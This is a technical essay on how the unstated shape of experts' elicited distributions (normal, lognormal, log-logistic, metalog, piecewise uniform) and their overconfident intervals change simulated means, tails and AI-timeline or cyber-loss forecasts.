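Suppose each simulated future has one constant doubling time, and the target is 15 doublings away, enough to lengthen a 15-minute horizon to about four working years.

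| Fit to the same 80% interval | Median time for 15 doublings | Chance of under 15 months | Chance of over 270 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal on the doubling time | 86 months | 3.1% | 7 in 10 million |
| Normal on the doubling rate | 59 months | practically zero | 3.8% |
| Lognormal on either | 71 months | 0.09% | 0.4% |

The two normal fits put the median arrival more than two years apart, but their tails differ in the opposite direction. The normal on the doubling time has the latest median and the highest chance of very fast progress, while the normal on the rate has the earliest median and the highest chance of very slow progress. Both fits place 1.2% of the probability below zero, where the result makes no sense. The table includes that share in "under 15 months" for the doubling time and in "over 270 months" for the rate.

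This is a good reason to prefer a lognormal for a quantity that people could describe as either a time or a rate. But it doesn't show that the expert's uncertainty is lognormal, and a log-logistic has the same property and the same median. A single year of later data doesn't help much in choosing between the three fits either. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* reports that the 50% time horizon measured by METR, a research organisation, doubled roughly every 3.5 months in 2025. Under the three fits, the probability of a doubling time that short or shorter was between 19% and 40%.

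### Why medians usually move less

An expert's interval limits where the median can fall but not how far the upper tail extends. Most simulated futures draw most of their inputs from inside the experts' intervals, and these futures determine the middle percentiles of the output. The mean and the extreme percentiles depend more on draws from outside the intervals. In the loss example, the widened log-uniform, the lognormal and the log-logistic share a median, but their means range from 25 to 39 and their 99.9th percentiles from 128 to 2,216.

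However, those three families are all symmetric on the same scale. Changing the scale can move the median more than the mean. Switching from a normal to a lognormal divides the median loss by five but the mean by only 1.9. Forecasts of arrival dates usually report medians, so the choice of scale (time, rate or logarithm) may well matter more for them than the weight of the tail. The rule also fails for a long sum of skewed inputs, because the median of the sum depends on the inputs' means. It fails too for any percentile that the expert stated directly, because that percentile is the same under every fit.

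The width of the interval also matters. Haas (1997), in *Importance of Distributional Form in Characterizing Inputs to Monte Carlo Risk Assessments*, compared the lognormal with three other skewed families and found that their upper tails differed less when the standard deviation was smaller than the mean. For a lognormal, this means that U is less than about 15 times L at 90% confidence, or about 8 times L at 80%. The doubling time's ratio of 3.6 is well below both limits, and the loss's ratio of 100 is far above them. Haas also found that distinguishing the families reliably takes more than 200 observations for the wider distributions. Modellers who turn to experts because they lack data will rarely have that many.

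### Cut-offs and too few draws

Modellers often discard impossible or implausible values, and the cut-off they choose can matter more than the distribution family. Discarding every simulated loss above $1 billion lowers the lognormal mean slightly, from $26.6 million to $25.9 million, but lowers the log-logistic mean from $38.8 million to $26.2 million. The two means are then almost equal, but only because the modeller has assumed that losses above $1 billion cannot happen.

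EPA's 2001 guide advises that a distribution's upper cut-off matters most when the input is in a formula's numerator, and its lower cut-off when the input is in the denominator. For example, the time for 15 doublings is 15 divided by the doubling rate, so under the normal fit, rates just above zero give extremely long times. Even after the modeller discards the negative rates, the average time is infinite. Setting a minimum rate makes the average finite, but each time the modeller lowers that minimum tenfold, the average grows by nine or ten months, while the median barely changes.

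A simulation can also hide a real difference between distribution families if it uses too few draws. A loss above $1 billion has a 1 in 2,000 chance under the lognormal, so 10,000 draws will contain about five. That count typically varies by about two in either direction, which is nearly half the estimate. Reducing the typical error to 10% takes about 200,000 draws. With only 1,000 draws, about three runs in five contain no such loss. A modeller who compared the normal and the lognormal using 1,000 draws each would probably see no such losses under either and might conclude that the choice of family made no difference.

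RIVM's *Variability diagnostics*, a manual page from the Dutch public health institute, sets a minimum of 10,000 draws for estimating the 99.99th percentile. That is barely enough, since on average only one draw falls beyond the percentile. Means can also be unstable. Under the log-logistic fit to the loss, a typical run misses the rare enormous losses, so its average is too low. Medians need far fewer draws but still vary between runs. In a May 2025 update to the timelines forecast, Lifland lists how much each model change moved the median date and warns that these effects, each from 5,000 simulations, are not precise to within a month or two.

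EPA's 1997 principles recommend running more simulations than seem necessary and repeating them with fresh random numbers to check whether the results are stable. If the tails of the results are still unstable, the principles advise checking the quality of the information about the tails of the inputs. Running more simulations reduces random error but can't correct a tail that the expert never described.

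### A short test

Three questions give a reasonable first idea of whether the choice of family matters for a published estimate:

1. **Which statistic does it report?** For a median, check the scale, such as time or rate, or dollars or orders of magnitude. For a mean or the chance of an extreme outcome, check the tail as well.
2. **Through which function does the input pass?** In a sum, look for the input with the heaviest tail. In a product, expect differences in the mean to compound. A logarithm removes most of the upper tail's influence, and division makes values near zero important. With a threshold, see how far it lies from a percentile that the expert gave.
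3. **How wide is U/L?** At a ratio of 2, the family hardly matters except for very rare events. Above about 15 at 90% confidence, or 8 at 80%, it can change means and extremes several-fold.

For the 15 doublings, the statistic is a median and the ratio is 3.6, so the choice between time and rate matters a good deal, while the weight of the tail hardly matters. The chance of a billion-dollar loss depends almost entirely on the distribution family, because the threshold is ten times the expert's upper limit and the ratio is 100.

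## What do elicitation methods do about the shape experts did not state?

In the Sheffield method, a facilitator fits several families of distributions and asks the experts to check what the chosen one implies. Cooke's Classical Model uses the same simple kind of curve for every expert. A newer approach uses flexible families that pass exactly through whatever percentiles the expert gives. All three methods must still assume something about values beyond the last stated percentile. In the loss example, those assumptions put the chance of a loss above $1 billion anywhere from zero to 1 in 200.

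### The Sheffield method

SHELF, the Sheffield Elicitation Framework, is a package of documents, templates and software by Tony O'Hagan and Jeremy Oakley. In Oakley's web app *SHELF Elicitation*, each expert enters plausible limits, a median and, usually, two quartiles. After a discussion, the group agrees on a few probabilities that a "rational impartial observer" would hold. The facilitator then picks one of 11 shapes or lets the software select the best fit. The app displays percentiles of the fitted curve, by default the 10th and 90th. If these look wrong to the experts, the facilitator can change the judgements or choose another shape.

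For each family, the software looks for the parameters that minimise the sum of squared differences between the stated and the fitted probabilities. Oakley (2021), in *Getting Started with SHELF*, gives an example about a candidate's share of the vote. Two experts agree that there is a 25% chance of a share of 25% or less, a 50% chance of 30% or less, and a 75% chance of 40% or less. Some of the fits are:

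| Fitted family | Chance of a share of 40% or less | 95th percentile of the share |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 77.2% | 50.4% |
| Beta, from 0 to 100% | 77.0% | 51.2% |
| Gamma | 76.9% | 53.2% |
| Lognormal | 76.7% | 55.3% |
| Log-t | 76.8% | 64.1% |
| Histogram | 75.0% | 88% |

The smooth curves differ by only about half a percentage point in the probability they give to a share of 40% or less, but their 95th percentiles differ by almost 14 points. The histogram matches all three judgements exactly and has by far the highest 95th percentile. It spreads the top quarter of the probability evenly between 40% and the upper limit of 100%, which puts the 95th percentile four-fifths of the way along that range, at 88%. A closer fit to the stated points is therefore little evidence that the tail is accurate.

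Feedback can catch a bad tail only if the facilitator asks about values far enough into the tail. At the 90th percentile, which the app displays by default, the normal distribution gives a share of 46% and the log-t distribution gives 51%, and an expert might accept either. At the 99th percentile, the normal gives 58% and the log-t gives about 127%, which is impossible for a share.

The log-t is the distribution of a quantity whose logarithm follows Student's t, a bell curve with heavier tails than the normal. In Oakley's example it has the smallest fitting error, so automatic selection would choose it. Oakley suggests using the beta instead, because it probably fits well enough and has the right limits.

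The fitting function can exclude the log-t when selecting the best fit, and one of SHELF's apps does so by default. Oakley's *Fit distributions to elicited probabilities* (2024), the function's documentation, gives no reason, but a likely one is that the log-t has no finite mean. According to *log_t function*, a manual page for another statistics package, the log-t's mean and all higher moments are undefined or infinite. Student's t has a power-law tail, and exponentiating the variable makes the tail heavier than any power law. If a modeller used the log-t because the software selected it, the average cost in a later simulation would never converge, even though the curve had passed close to every judgement.

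Excluding the log-t removes the worst case, but the ranking still can't measure the tail. In the same example, one expert had separately given a median of 30% and quartiles of 25% and 35%. A normal curve and a Student's t both fit these exactly. The software ranks the normal first because its squared error is about 10⁻³¹, against about 10⁻¹¹ for the t, but that difference reflects only how precisely the computer solved each fit. According to the documentation, the best fit to three asymmetric judgements will probably be a skew-normal, because it has three parameters.

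A default setting can also determine how heavy the tails are. Student's t has a parameter called the degrees of freedom, and lower values make its tails heavier. SHELF doesn't fit this parameter. The function sets it to 3 by default, but the app that Oakley describes in *Elicit judgements and fit distributions interactively* sets it to 10. Both versions of Student's t and the normal exactly match the judgements of the expert with quartiles of 25% and 35%, but the chance of a vote share above 60% is about 1 in 100 with 3 degrees of freedom, 1 in 1,100 with 10, and 1 in 39,000 under the normal.

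The same app offers a "roulette" method, in which the expert distributes chips among bins that each cover a range of values. The app warns that it smooths probability from neighbouring bins into empty ones, even if the expert left the top bins empty to mean that those values are impossible. The facilitator can prevent this by setting a hard limit and choosing a distribution family that respects it.

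More judgements near the middle of a distribution don't necessarily settle the shape of its tails. In *On the elicitation of continuous, symmetric, unimodal distributions*, Gosling describes an expert whose median and quartiles match a standard normal curve, as do the 10th and 90th percentiles the expert then adds. If the analyst allows for imprecise answers, a Cauchy curve still fits all five judgements. Under one such Cauchy, the chance of a value above 5 is about 3.5%, compared with 3 in 10 million under the normal. Gosling thinks the tail often makes little difference, but can matter a great deal when there are no data or when the data are far from what the expert expected. He recommends testing different tails and showing experts what the fitted curve implies, but acknowledges that feedback can't make their judgements perfectly precise.

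### The Classical Model

Roger Cooke's Classical Model usually asks for the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles. Experts also answer test questions whose true answers the analyst knows or will learn, and the model gives more weight to experts who do well on them. Rongen, Nane and colleagues (2025) explain in *Continuous Distributions and Measures of Statistical Accuracy for Structured Expert Judgment* that the accuracy score depends only on how many true values fall into each of the intervals between the percentiles. The score therefore requires no assumption about the distribution's shape. The analyst needs a full curve only to measure how concentrated an expert's distribution is and to combine the experts' distributions.

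The model uses the curve that adds the least information to a background distribution the analyst chooses, while still matching the percentiles. With a flat background, the curve is piecewise uniform. It spreads 45% of the probability evenly between the 5th percentile and the median, 45% evenly between the median and the 95th percentile, and the remaining 5% at each end evenly out to a limit.

The experts don't give the limits of the distribution, so analysts set them. They usually take the lowest and highest values that any expert gave for the question, along with the true value if they know it, and extend the range at each end by 10% of its width. This extension, called the overshoot, determines how large the losses in the top 5% can be.

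Suppose the expert on computer crime adds a median of 10 to the interval from 1 to 100, again in millions of dollars, and is the only expert. The range is 99 wide, so a 10% overshoot puts the upper limit at 109.9. With a lower limit of zero, the mean loss is 32.5 and a loss above 1,000 is impossible. If a second expert gives a 95th percentile of 1,000, the upper limit rises to 1,099.9 for both experts, and the first expert's top 5% stretches from 100 to almost 1,100. The first expert's mean rises to 57.2 and the chance of a loss above 1,000 to 0.5%, although that expert's answers haven't changed. With a 20% overshoot, the chance would be 0.9%.

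Spreading probability evenly also affects the middle of the distribution. Between a median of 10 and a 95th percentile of 100, a loss of 15 is as likely as a loss of 95. The chance of a loss above 50 is 30%, compared with 13% under a lognormal with the same three percentiles. With a background that is flat in orders of magnitude, the chance would be about 19%. As with the uniform distribution, an analyst who wants to assume as little as possible still has to choose a scale.

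### Curves that pass through every stated point

A two-parameter family usually misses at least one of three stated percentiles. Quantile-parameterised distributions avoid this because the stated percentiles define the curve. The best known is the metalog, which Keelin introduced in 2016. With three terms, the value at probability u is

Q(u) = a₁ + a₂ ln(u/(1 − u)) + a₃ (u − 0.5) ln(u/(1 − u)).

Entering three percentiles gives three linear equations, which a computer solves for a₁, a₂ and a₃. More percentiles allow more terms. The curve is guaranteed to pass through every point only if it has as many terms as points (Perepolkin, Goodrich and Sahlin, 2023, *Hybrid elicitation and quantile-parametrized likelihood*). With fewer terms, it is an approximation.

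The formula also implies that the metalog's upper tail is exponential. As u approaches 1, u − 0.5 approaches 0.5 while the logarithm grows without limit, so the value grows in proportion to ln(1/(1 − u)). Each equal increase in the value therefore divides the remaining probability by about the same factor. The fourth and fifth terms, a₄(u − 0.5) and a₅(u − 0.5)², approach fixed numbers, so adding a fourth and fifth percentile to the fit can change how quickly the tail falls, but the tail remains exponential.

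A metalog doesn't always exist for a given set of percentiles. If the expert on computer crime gives 1, 10 and 100, the equations have a solution, but it puts the 10th percentile at about −0.07, below the 5th percentile of 1, which is impossible for any distribution. The usual fix is to add a limit. With a lower limit of zero, the software fits the metalog to the logarithm of the loss, so the exponential tail applies to the logarithm and the loss itself has a power-law tail. For these three percentiles, the result is exactly the log-logistic, with a tail index of 1.28. An analyst who adds a lower limit only to rule out negative losses therefore also makes the upper tail much heavier.

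Other families start from the normal curve. With a lower limit of zero, the Johnson family that Hadlock and Bickel proposed in 2017 turns percentiles of 1, 10 and 100 into a lognormal. The Myerson family gives the same result but calculates its own lower limit from the percentiles. Both families have versions that replace the normal with a heavier-tailed curve. Perepolkin and colleagues describe a Myerson version that uses the hyperbolic secant, a bell curve with slightly heavier tails than the logistic.

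The following curves all have a 5th percentile of 1, a median of 10 and a 95th percentile of 100:

| Curve | Mean | 99th percentile | Chance above 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical Model, one expert | 32.5 | 108 | 0 |
| Johnson, lower limit of zero | 26.6 | 260 | 1 in 2,000 |
| Metalog, lower limit of zero | 38.8 | 364 | 1 in 362 |
| Myerson, hyperbolic secant | 67.8 | 430 | 1 in 254 |
| Classical Model, second expert at 1,000 | 57.2 | 900 | 1 in 200 |

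Unlike the normal and lognormal fits to the bare interval, these curves have the same median, because the expert stated it. Their means still differ by a factor of 2.5.

Perepolkin and colleagues suggest choosing among them by asking the expert for one more percentile, outside the original three. If the answer is more extreme than the fitted curve implies, the analyst moves to a family with a heavier tail. Suppose the expert gives a 99th percentile of 400 and the analyst's initial Johnson curve implies 260. The Johnson curve's tail is then too light, and the hyperbolic secant version comes closest. The new curve may not match the extra answer exactly, but a metalog with four terms could, if a valid one exists. The method works only as well as the expert can judge a 1-in-100 event, and the formula still determines the curve's shape beyond the 99th percentile.

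### The Delft test

Rongen and colleagues compared the piecewise uniform curve with the metalog using 6,864 estimates by 530 experts from 49 Classical Model studies. All the estimates were for test questions with known answers.

Part of their study shows how much the tail can affect a judgement about the experts themselves. The researchers scored each expert with five statistical tests of accuracy and counted how many passed, meaning that the test didn't reject the expert's accuracy at the 5% level.

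| Test | Experts who pass, piecewise uniform | Experts who pass, metalog |
|---|---|---|
| Chi-square (the model's standard test) | 27% | 27% |
| Continuous ranked probability score | 32% | 18% |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov | 58% | 49% |
| Cramér–von Mises | 62% | 48% |
| Anderson–Darling | 46% | 17% |

The standard test gives the same result under both curves because it uses only the intervals between the percentiles. The other four tests use the exact position of each true value on the fitted curve. Many true values fell outside the experts' ranges. The piecewise uniform curve often has very wide tails, because the most extreme expert sets the limit for everyone, so a true value just outside an expert's range counts as only slightly surprising. The metalog's tail depends mainly on the expert's own percentiles, so the same miss usually counts as much more surprising. The Anderson–Darling test gives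 extra weight to the tails, and the share of experts who pass it falls by more than half when the metalog replaces the piecewise uniform curve.

The researchers also tested whether either curve could predict an expert's answers for percentiles it had not been fitted to. In 17 of the studies, experts had given their 5th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 95th percentiles. The researchers removed the 25th and 75th, fitted both curves to the other three, and checked where the removed values fell on each curve. Neither curve predicted them well, though the piecewise uniform did better on average. The metalog put too much probability near the median.

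In about 20% of the experts' estimates, the 25th percentile was exactly halfway between the 5th and the 50th. The piecewise uniform curve places that midpoint at the 27.5th percentile, so it necessarily comes close to matching these estimates. Some of these experts may have chosen the midpoint because it was easy to calculate, not because it matched a belief they already held. In that case, part of the piecewise uniform's advantage comes from how people answer such questions.

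Rongen and colleagues conclude that analysts who want a more accurate curve should ask for more percentiles. They recommend the piecewise uniform distribution as the default because it assumes little and always works. To fit the metalog to many of the estimates, they had to add limits or split the curve at the median. But asking for more percentiles hardly improved the combined forecast. Basing the experts' weights on five percentiles instead of three raised the combined accuracy score by an average of 0.008, with a standard deviation of 0.09.

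One reason may be that combining experts smooths out the individual curves. Ten experts with three percentiles each give the combined curve 30 points where its slope can change, so the rule for filling the gaps matters less. Beyond the highest percentile anyone gave, the combined curve still depends entirely on the assumed tail. The removed percentiles were also well inside the experts' ranges, so the test is good evidence that neither curve reliably describes the middle of an expert's distribution, but it doesn't show which one better describes the last 5%.

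### A case where the details hardly mattered

Health economists often need a distribution for a medical quantity that no study has measured. Grigore, Peters and colleagues (2016), in *A comparison of two methods for expert elicitation in health technology assessments*, tested whether the method of asking experts for one changed the result. Their model compared two drugs for advanced prostate cancer. One can cause a temporary surge in testosterone, which may compress the spinal cord. One input to the model was the share of patients with this complication who become paraplegic, for which the original analysis had used a uniform distribution from 0 to 1.

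Six clinical experts answered in two formats. In one, they built a histogram by placing crosses on a chart. In the other, they gave a lowest, highest and most likely value, then probabilities for four intervals between them. The researchers combined the answers from each format with and without weights for accuracy. Across the resulting four versions, the average cost of an extra year of life in full health ranged from £162,600 to £175,500, a difference of about 8%. Even the lowest figure was more than five times the study's £30,000 threshold, so the conclusion about cost-effectiveness was the same each time.

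Grigore and colleagues fitted a beta distribution to the answers in both formats, so they didn't test the choice of family directly. Another family would probably have made little difference here, because the result was far from the threshold and a share can't exceed 1, which rules out a long tail. For example, if an expert's 95th percentile is 0.6, the top 5% of the distribution adds between 0.03 and 0.05 to the mean, whatever its shape.

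The starting distribution did affect another output, the estimated value of further research, which fell by 74% to 86% when the experts' distributions replaced the uniform distribution. This estimate depends on how uncertain the decision is, and a uniform distribution from 0 to 1 treats every possible share as equally likely.

### Climate sensitivity and ice sheets

Climate sensitivity is the long-run warming caused by a doubling of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. In 2013 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) judged that it was "likely" to be between 1.5 and 4.5°C, where "likely" means a probability of at least 66%. If an analyst treats this as a central 66% interval, three familiar families give:

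| Family | Chance above 6°C | Chance above 10°C | Mean of warming squared | Mean of warming cubed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 2.8% | 4 in a million | 11.5 | 49 |
| Lognormal | 7.3% | 1.0% | 13.1 | 78 |
| Log-logistic | 8.2% | 2.0% | 17.9 | infinite |

The upper end is only three times the lower end. If this were a 90% interval, the choice of distribution family would matter much less. But a 66% interval leaves 17% of the probability above its upper end, compared with 5% for a 90% interval. All three fits are also consistent with the IPCC's judgment that warming above 6°C is "very unlikely", meaning a probability of at most 10%.

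The last two columns show that the tail's importance depends on how the estimate is used. For the same expert range, the lognormal gives an expected damage 14% higher than the normal does if economic damage grows with the square of warming. If damage grows with the cube, the lognormal's figure is 58% higher and the log-logistic's is infinite.

The economist Martin Weitzman made a more general version of this argument in 2009. The expected cost of climate change can be infinite if the tail is heavy enough and the model puts no limit on how much people would value avoiding ruin. Critics, including William Nordhaus and Robert Pindyck, replied that if the model limits that value, the expected cost is finite even with a heavy tail. Anyone modeling expected harm from AI therefore has to choose both a distribution and a way to value its most extreme outcomes.

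Estimates of sea-level rise raise a similar problem. In 2013, Bamber and Aspinall used the Classical Model to combine experts' judgements about the ice sheets of Greenland and Antarctica. Percentiles for each ice sheet's contribution can't simply be added to get a total, so the analyst needs a full distribution for each contribution, including the parts the experts didn't describe. De Vries and van de Wal objected in 2015 that the high-end estimate was sensitive to the assumed shape and minimum of those distributions. They also objected to how the study handled disagreement among the experts, so the dispute doesn't isolate the effect of the distribution family.

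### When the unstated shape is harmless

The unstated upper tail can change the mean more when the largest possible value, M, is far above the 95th percentile, U. The top 5% of the distribution adds between 0.05U and 0.05M to the mean, so the tail's shape can change the mean by at most 0.05(M − U). For the share of patients who become paraplegic, this limit is less than 0.05, because a share cannot exceed 1. For a cyber loss with a 95th percentile of $100 million and a cap of $10 billion, it is $495 million, far more than any of the means in the loss example.

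Whether the amount matters depends on how far the estimate is from the point at which the decision would change. In the prostate cancer model that distance was large, so even a fairly crude distribution would have been good enough. For an estimate close to a threshold, a small shift could change the decision. When harm grows faster than the uncertain quantity, as with the cube of warming, the bound applies to the harm, so U and M must be losses rather than degrees.

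The bound covers only the upper tail. The shape of the middle can matter too, as the 30% and 13% chances of a loss above $50 million show, but an analyst can reduce that uncertainty by asking experts for more percentiles. Asking for more extreme percentiles also reduces uncertainty about the upper tail. If the 99th percentile is known to be $400 million and the cap is still $10 billion, the distribution of losses above the 99th percentile can change the mean by at most $96 million.

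## Are experts' intervals wide enough for the shape to be the main problem?

Experts' intervals are usually too narrow for the shape to be the main problem. Every fit so far assumes that the expert's 5th and 95th percentiles are correct, but when researchers check 90% intervals against known answers, only about half tend to contain the truth. If the interval in the loss example has only a 50% chance of containing the true loss, the chance of a loss above $1 billion under a lognormal rises from 0.05% to about 9%. Treating it as a 90% interval and switching to a log-logistic raises that chance only to 0.28%.

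### Tests with known answers

In the classic experiments, people answer a question such as "In what year was the first flight of a hot air balloon?" with a low and a high value, and say how sure they are that the answer lies between them. Soll and Klayman (2004), in *Overconfidence in interval estimates*, found that people's ranges were systematically too narrow for what they knew, sometimes only 40% as wide as they should have been. This is close to the result for a normal distribution, where a 90% interval that contains the true value only half the time is 41% as wide as it should be. Moore and Healy call this kind of overconfidence overprecision.

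Trivia questions may be a poor guide to how well experts estimate in their own field. McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv (2008), in a later paper also called *Overconfidence in interval estimates*, gave the same 40 questions to 43 IT professionals and 92 students at the University of California, San Diego. Half the questions were about the IT industry and half about the university, so each group was expert in one half. Participants knew to expect about four misses in 40, but their intervals missed the answer about 60% of the time. When the answer was a percentage, experts' intervals contained it 44% of the time and novices' 41%. For quantities, the figures were 43% and 36%.

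On the percentage questions, the experts' ranges were centred closer to the truth but narrower, and the two effects on coverage nearly cancelled out. A modeller who consults experts can therefore expect a better central estimate but not much better coverage.

These participants knew the subject but didn't make such estimates for a living. The studies of professionals that McKenzie and colleagues review gave similar results. Russo and Schoemaker asked people in advertising, petroleum and money management about their own fields, and their 90% and 95% intervals typically contained the true value 40% to 60% of the time. In another study, experts and novices predicted exchange rates a day or a week ahead, and their 90% intervals contained the actual rate 40% to 56% of the time.

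### Expert panels

Studies that use Cooke's Classical Model are closer to what an AI risk modeller does, because the analysts recruit specialists and test them on questions from their own field. *Scoring rules and performance, new analysis of expert judgment data* (Nane and Cooke, 2024) uses almost the same data as the Delft test, in which many true values fell outside the experts' ranges.

In one panel, 20 experts on ice sheets each answered 16 test questions. Between 173 and 192 of their 320 intervals, or 54% to 60%, contained the true value. The count is a range because the listed positions of the true values on the experts' distributions are rounded, which leaves 19 cases unclear. One expert's intervals contained 14 or 15 of the 16 true values, while another's contained only 3 or 4.

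The misses were unevenly spread across the questions. The true value was below the 5th percentile given by 15 of the 20 experts on the second question, and above the 95th percentile given by 15 on the last. When most of a panel misses on the same side, their ranges are centred in the wrong place and may also be too narrow.

### Questions about AI

In *You should forecast the future of AI*, the researcher Nicholas Carlini (2024) ran a public test of this kind for AI. He asked readers about 30 questions, about half of which required a range that the reader was 90% sure of. Carlini (2025) examined the answers before they could be graded. One question asked what share of the other participants the best AI system would beat in a programming contest by 2027. No possible result falls inside more than half of the readers' intervals, although anyone could have answered 0% to 100%. Some readers gave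 upper ends below 50%, a level that Carlini thought an existing model had probably already reached.

A single question is weak evidence of overconfidence, because well-calibrated people can all be wrong on the same question. Carlini saw the same overconfidence on every question, which is stronger evidence, though the respondents were a website's readers and not a selected panel. Their ranges also differed greatly in width. For the value of the leading AI companies, some readers gave $300 billion to $500 billion and one gave $2 billion to $20 trillion. If a modeller fitted a lognormal to each range, the second σ would be 18 times the first.

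Epoch AI, a research group, reviewed forecasts that 421 people made for the end of 2025. The review reports medians, so it shows how accurate the central estimates were but not how often people's intervals contained the actual result. The median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. For Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks, the forecast was 62% and the result was 82%. Forecasters expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion, and it was $30.4 billion.

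An interval can still contain the outcome when its median is off by a factor of nearly two. A lognormal with a median of $16 billion would have contained the revenue figure if its 90% interval ran from $8.4 billion to $30.4 billion or wider. That range isn't especially wide for a young industry growing several-fold a year.

### Interval width against distribution family

Suppose intervals like the one from 1 to 100 contain the truth half the time, with the misses split evenly between the two sides. Then 1 and 100 are really the 25th and 75th percentiles. On a normal curve these lie 0.674 standard deviations from the centre, and the 5th and 95th lie 1.645 away, so σ must be 1.645/0.674 = 2.44 times as large, rising from 1.40 to 3.41. A loss of 1,000 is then 1.35 standard deviations above the median on the log scale, down from 3.29.

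The same calculation works for other hit rates. The median stays at 10 throughout, and losses are again in millions of dollars:

| Share of such intervals that hold the truth | σ multiplied by | Chance above 1,000, lognormal | Chance above 1,000, log-logistic | Lognormal mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 | 0.05% | 0.28% | 26.6 |
| 80% | 1.28 | 0.52% | 1.2% | 50.2 |
| 60% | 1.95 | 4.6% | 5.9% | 422 |
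| 50% | 2.44 | 8.9% | 10% | 3,390 |
| 40% | 3.14 | 14.7% | 15.5% | 154,000 |

A drop in coverage to about 83% is enough for the correction to matter as much as switching to a log-logistic. At 50% coverage, the two distributions give nearly the same result, because a loss of 1,000 is no longer far out in the tail of either one.

A modeller can't correct for overconfidence here by keeping the expert's percentiles and choosing a family with a heavier tail. Fixing the 95th percentile at 100 keeps the chance of a loss above 100 at 5%, when it should be 25%. The chance of a loss above 1,000 therefore can't exceed 5% either, while the corrected lognormal puts it at 8.9%. A heavier tail does raise the mean, but it would match the corrected mean only by luck.

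Widening the interval makes shape matter again, though, because the corrected mean of $3.4 billion comes largely from enormous losses. If the modeller counts every loss above $1 trillion as $1 trillion, the mean falls to $2.0 billion. At 40% coverage, the mean is $154 billion for a single attack, which is hard to take seriously. The correction is therefore fairly safe for estimating a probability, such as the chance of a loss above $1 billion, but estimating a mean also requires a defensible cap on losses.

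The modeller also has to choose between a dollar scale and a log scale before widening the interval. With a normal distribution, the corrected standard deviation is about 73, so a quarter of the losses are negative and a loss above 1,000 remains practically impossible. The corrected 95th percentile is 171 under the normal, 2,746 under the lognormal and 4,788 under the log-logistic. Interval width therefore matters more than the choice between the lognormal and the log-logistic, but widening the interval doesn't correct a model that uses dollars when the expert was thinking in orders of magnitude.

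### When the centre is wrong too

A hit rate of 50% doesn't prove that the ranges are too narrow, because they may be centered on the wrong value. Suppose the true losses follow a lognormal as wide as the expert's (σ = 1.40) but with a median of 100, ten times the expert's. The interval from 1 to 100 again contains the true loss half the time, and the same is true if the true median is 1.

| What is wrong | Coverage | Chance above 100 | Chance above 1,000 |
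|---|---|---|---|
| Range too narrow, centre right | 50% | 25% | 8.9% |
| Expert's centre ten times too low | 50% | 50% | 5% |
| Expert's centre ten times too high | 50% | 0.05% | 4 in 10 million |

A log-logistic fitted to the expert's interval gives 5% and 0.28% in all three cases. These estimates are too low in the first two cases and far too high in the third, because the log-logistic adds weight to both tails and leaves the median at 10. Multiplying σ by 2.44 gives the right estimates only in the first case.

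Test questions can separate the two errors. Rongen and colleagues measure overconfidence as the number of true values outside an expert's ranges divided by the expected number. They measure location bias as how far the share of true values below the expert's medians is from one half. All three cases in the table have an overconfidence ratio of 5, but the location bias is zero in the first and 0.45 in the others.

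Errors in the centre may also be harder to remove by adding experts. In *Wisdom or Madness*, Cooke (2025) studied 698 experts on 40 panels and found that the experts' medians tended to err in the same direction. Whether an interval contained the true value depended more on the individual expert.

Cooke also found that the percentage errors of 10,189 forecasts were so heavy-tailed that their average never stabilized. I think this is a weak argument for using heavy-tailed distributions to model losses.

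A forecast of a positive quantity can be too low by at most 100%, so the extreme errors in this measure come from forecasts that were far too high. These errors are weak evidence of how far a loss might exceed an expert's estimate.

### Asking in other ways

Soll and Klayman note that people are much less overconfident when they choose between two possible answers than when they give a range. Part of the overconfidence therefore comes from the format, and asking for the two ends in separate questions reduces it. In one comparison, 80% intervals contained the true value 39% of the time when people gave a range in a single answer, and 57% of the time when they gave the low and high values separately, which is still well short of 80%.

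Another remedy is to let experts choose their own confidence level, as the IDEA protocol does. *Inferring uncertainty from interval estimates* describes an experiment by Teigen and Jørgensen in which people gave intervals at a set confidence level, such as 90%, and then estimated that those intervals would be right only about 50% of the time. If the expert on computer crime gave $1 million to $100 million as a 90% interval and then put its chance of being right at 50%, the chance of a loss above $1 billion under a lognormal distribution would rise from 0.05% to 8.9% for the same interval.

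The modeller then has to convert the 50% interval to a 90% one, and the result depends on the conversion rule. With a best estimate of 10, the linear rule that Hemming and colleagues used for their graphs gives an upper end of 172, while the lognormal gives 2,746. An expert's honest 50% confidence level helps little if the expert thinks in multiples but the conversion widens the interval on a dollar scale.

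In a dissertation, Haran tested a third approach, in which the judge sees the whole range of possible values divided into intervals and gives a probability for each. This reduced overprecision and sometimes removed it. The approach works most naturally for quantities with known limits, such as percentages. For a loss, someone has to decide where the last interval ends, and that decision can cut off the tail. Carlini ran into this problem with a question that had an upper limit of $3 trillion, because a good number of readers reached that limit in their answers for 2030.

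### Forecasters who are well calibrated

Some experts give intervals that are about wide enough. In a 1982 study that McKenzie and colleagues review, professional auditors estimated account balances, and their 98% intervals contained the true balance 93% of the time. Their 50% and 80% intervals were, if anything, too wide. The auditors had detailed training in probability and a chance to revise their answers, so it isn't clear how much their expertise helped.

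Some of the Classical Model experts who pass the standard accuracy test could have done so by luck, since each answers only ten or so questions. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020) checked for this in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*. They shuffled the answers within each of 49 panels 1,000 times, creating artificial experts who differed only by chance. If the real experts also differed only by chance, two or three panels would have a higher average accuracy than 95% of their shuffled versions, but 20 did. Good calibration therefore seems to be partly a lasting trait, and test questions can be used to identify the people who have it.

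Combining experts helps even without such a test. When Cooke and colleagues gave every expert equal weight, the combined distributions scored an average of 0.54 for accuracy on questions held back for testing, where a perfectly calibrated forecaster would average 0.5. The analyst has to average the experts' probabilities, not the ends of their intervals. If one expert's range is 0 to 1 and another's is 10 to 11, averaging the ends gives 5 to 6, which neither expert believes. In the loss example, suppose a second expert gives an interval from 10 to 1,000, and so a 5% chance of a loss above 1,000. Averaging that with the first expert's 0.05% gives about 2.5%. Adding the second expert therefore moves the estimate about 11 times as far as switching to the log-logistic does.

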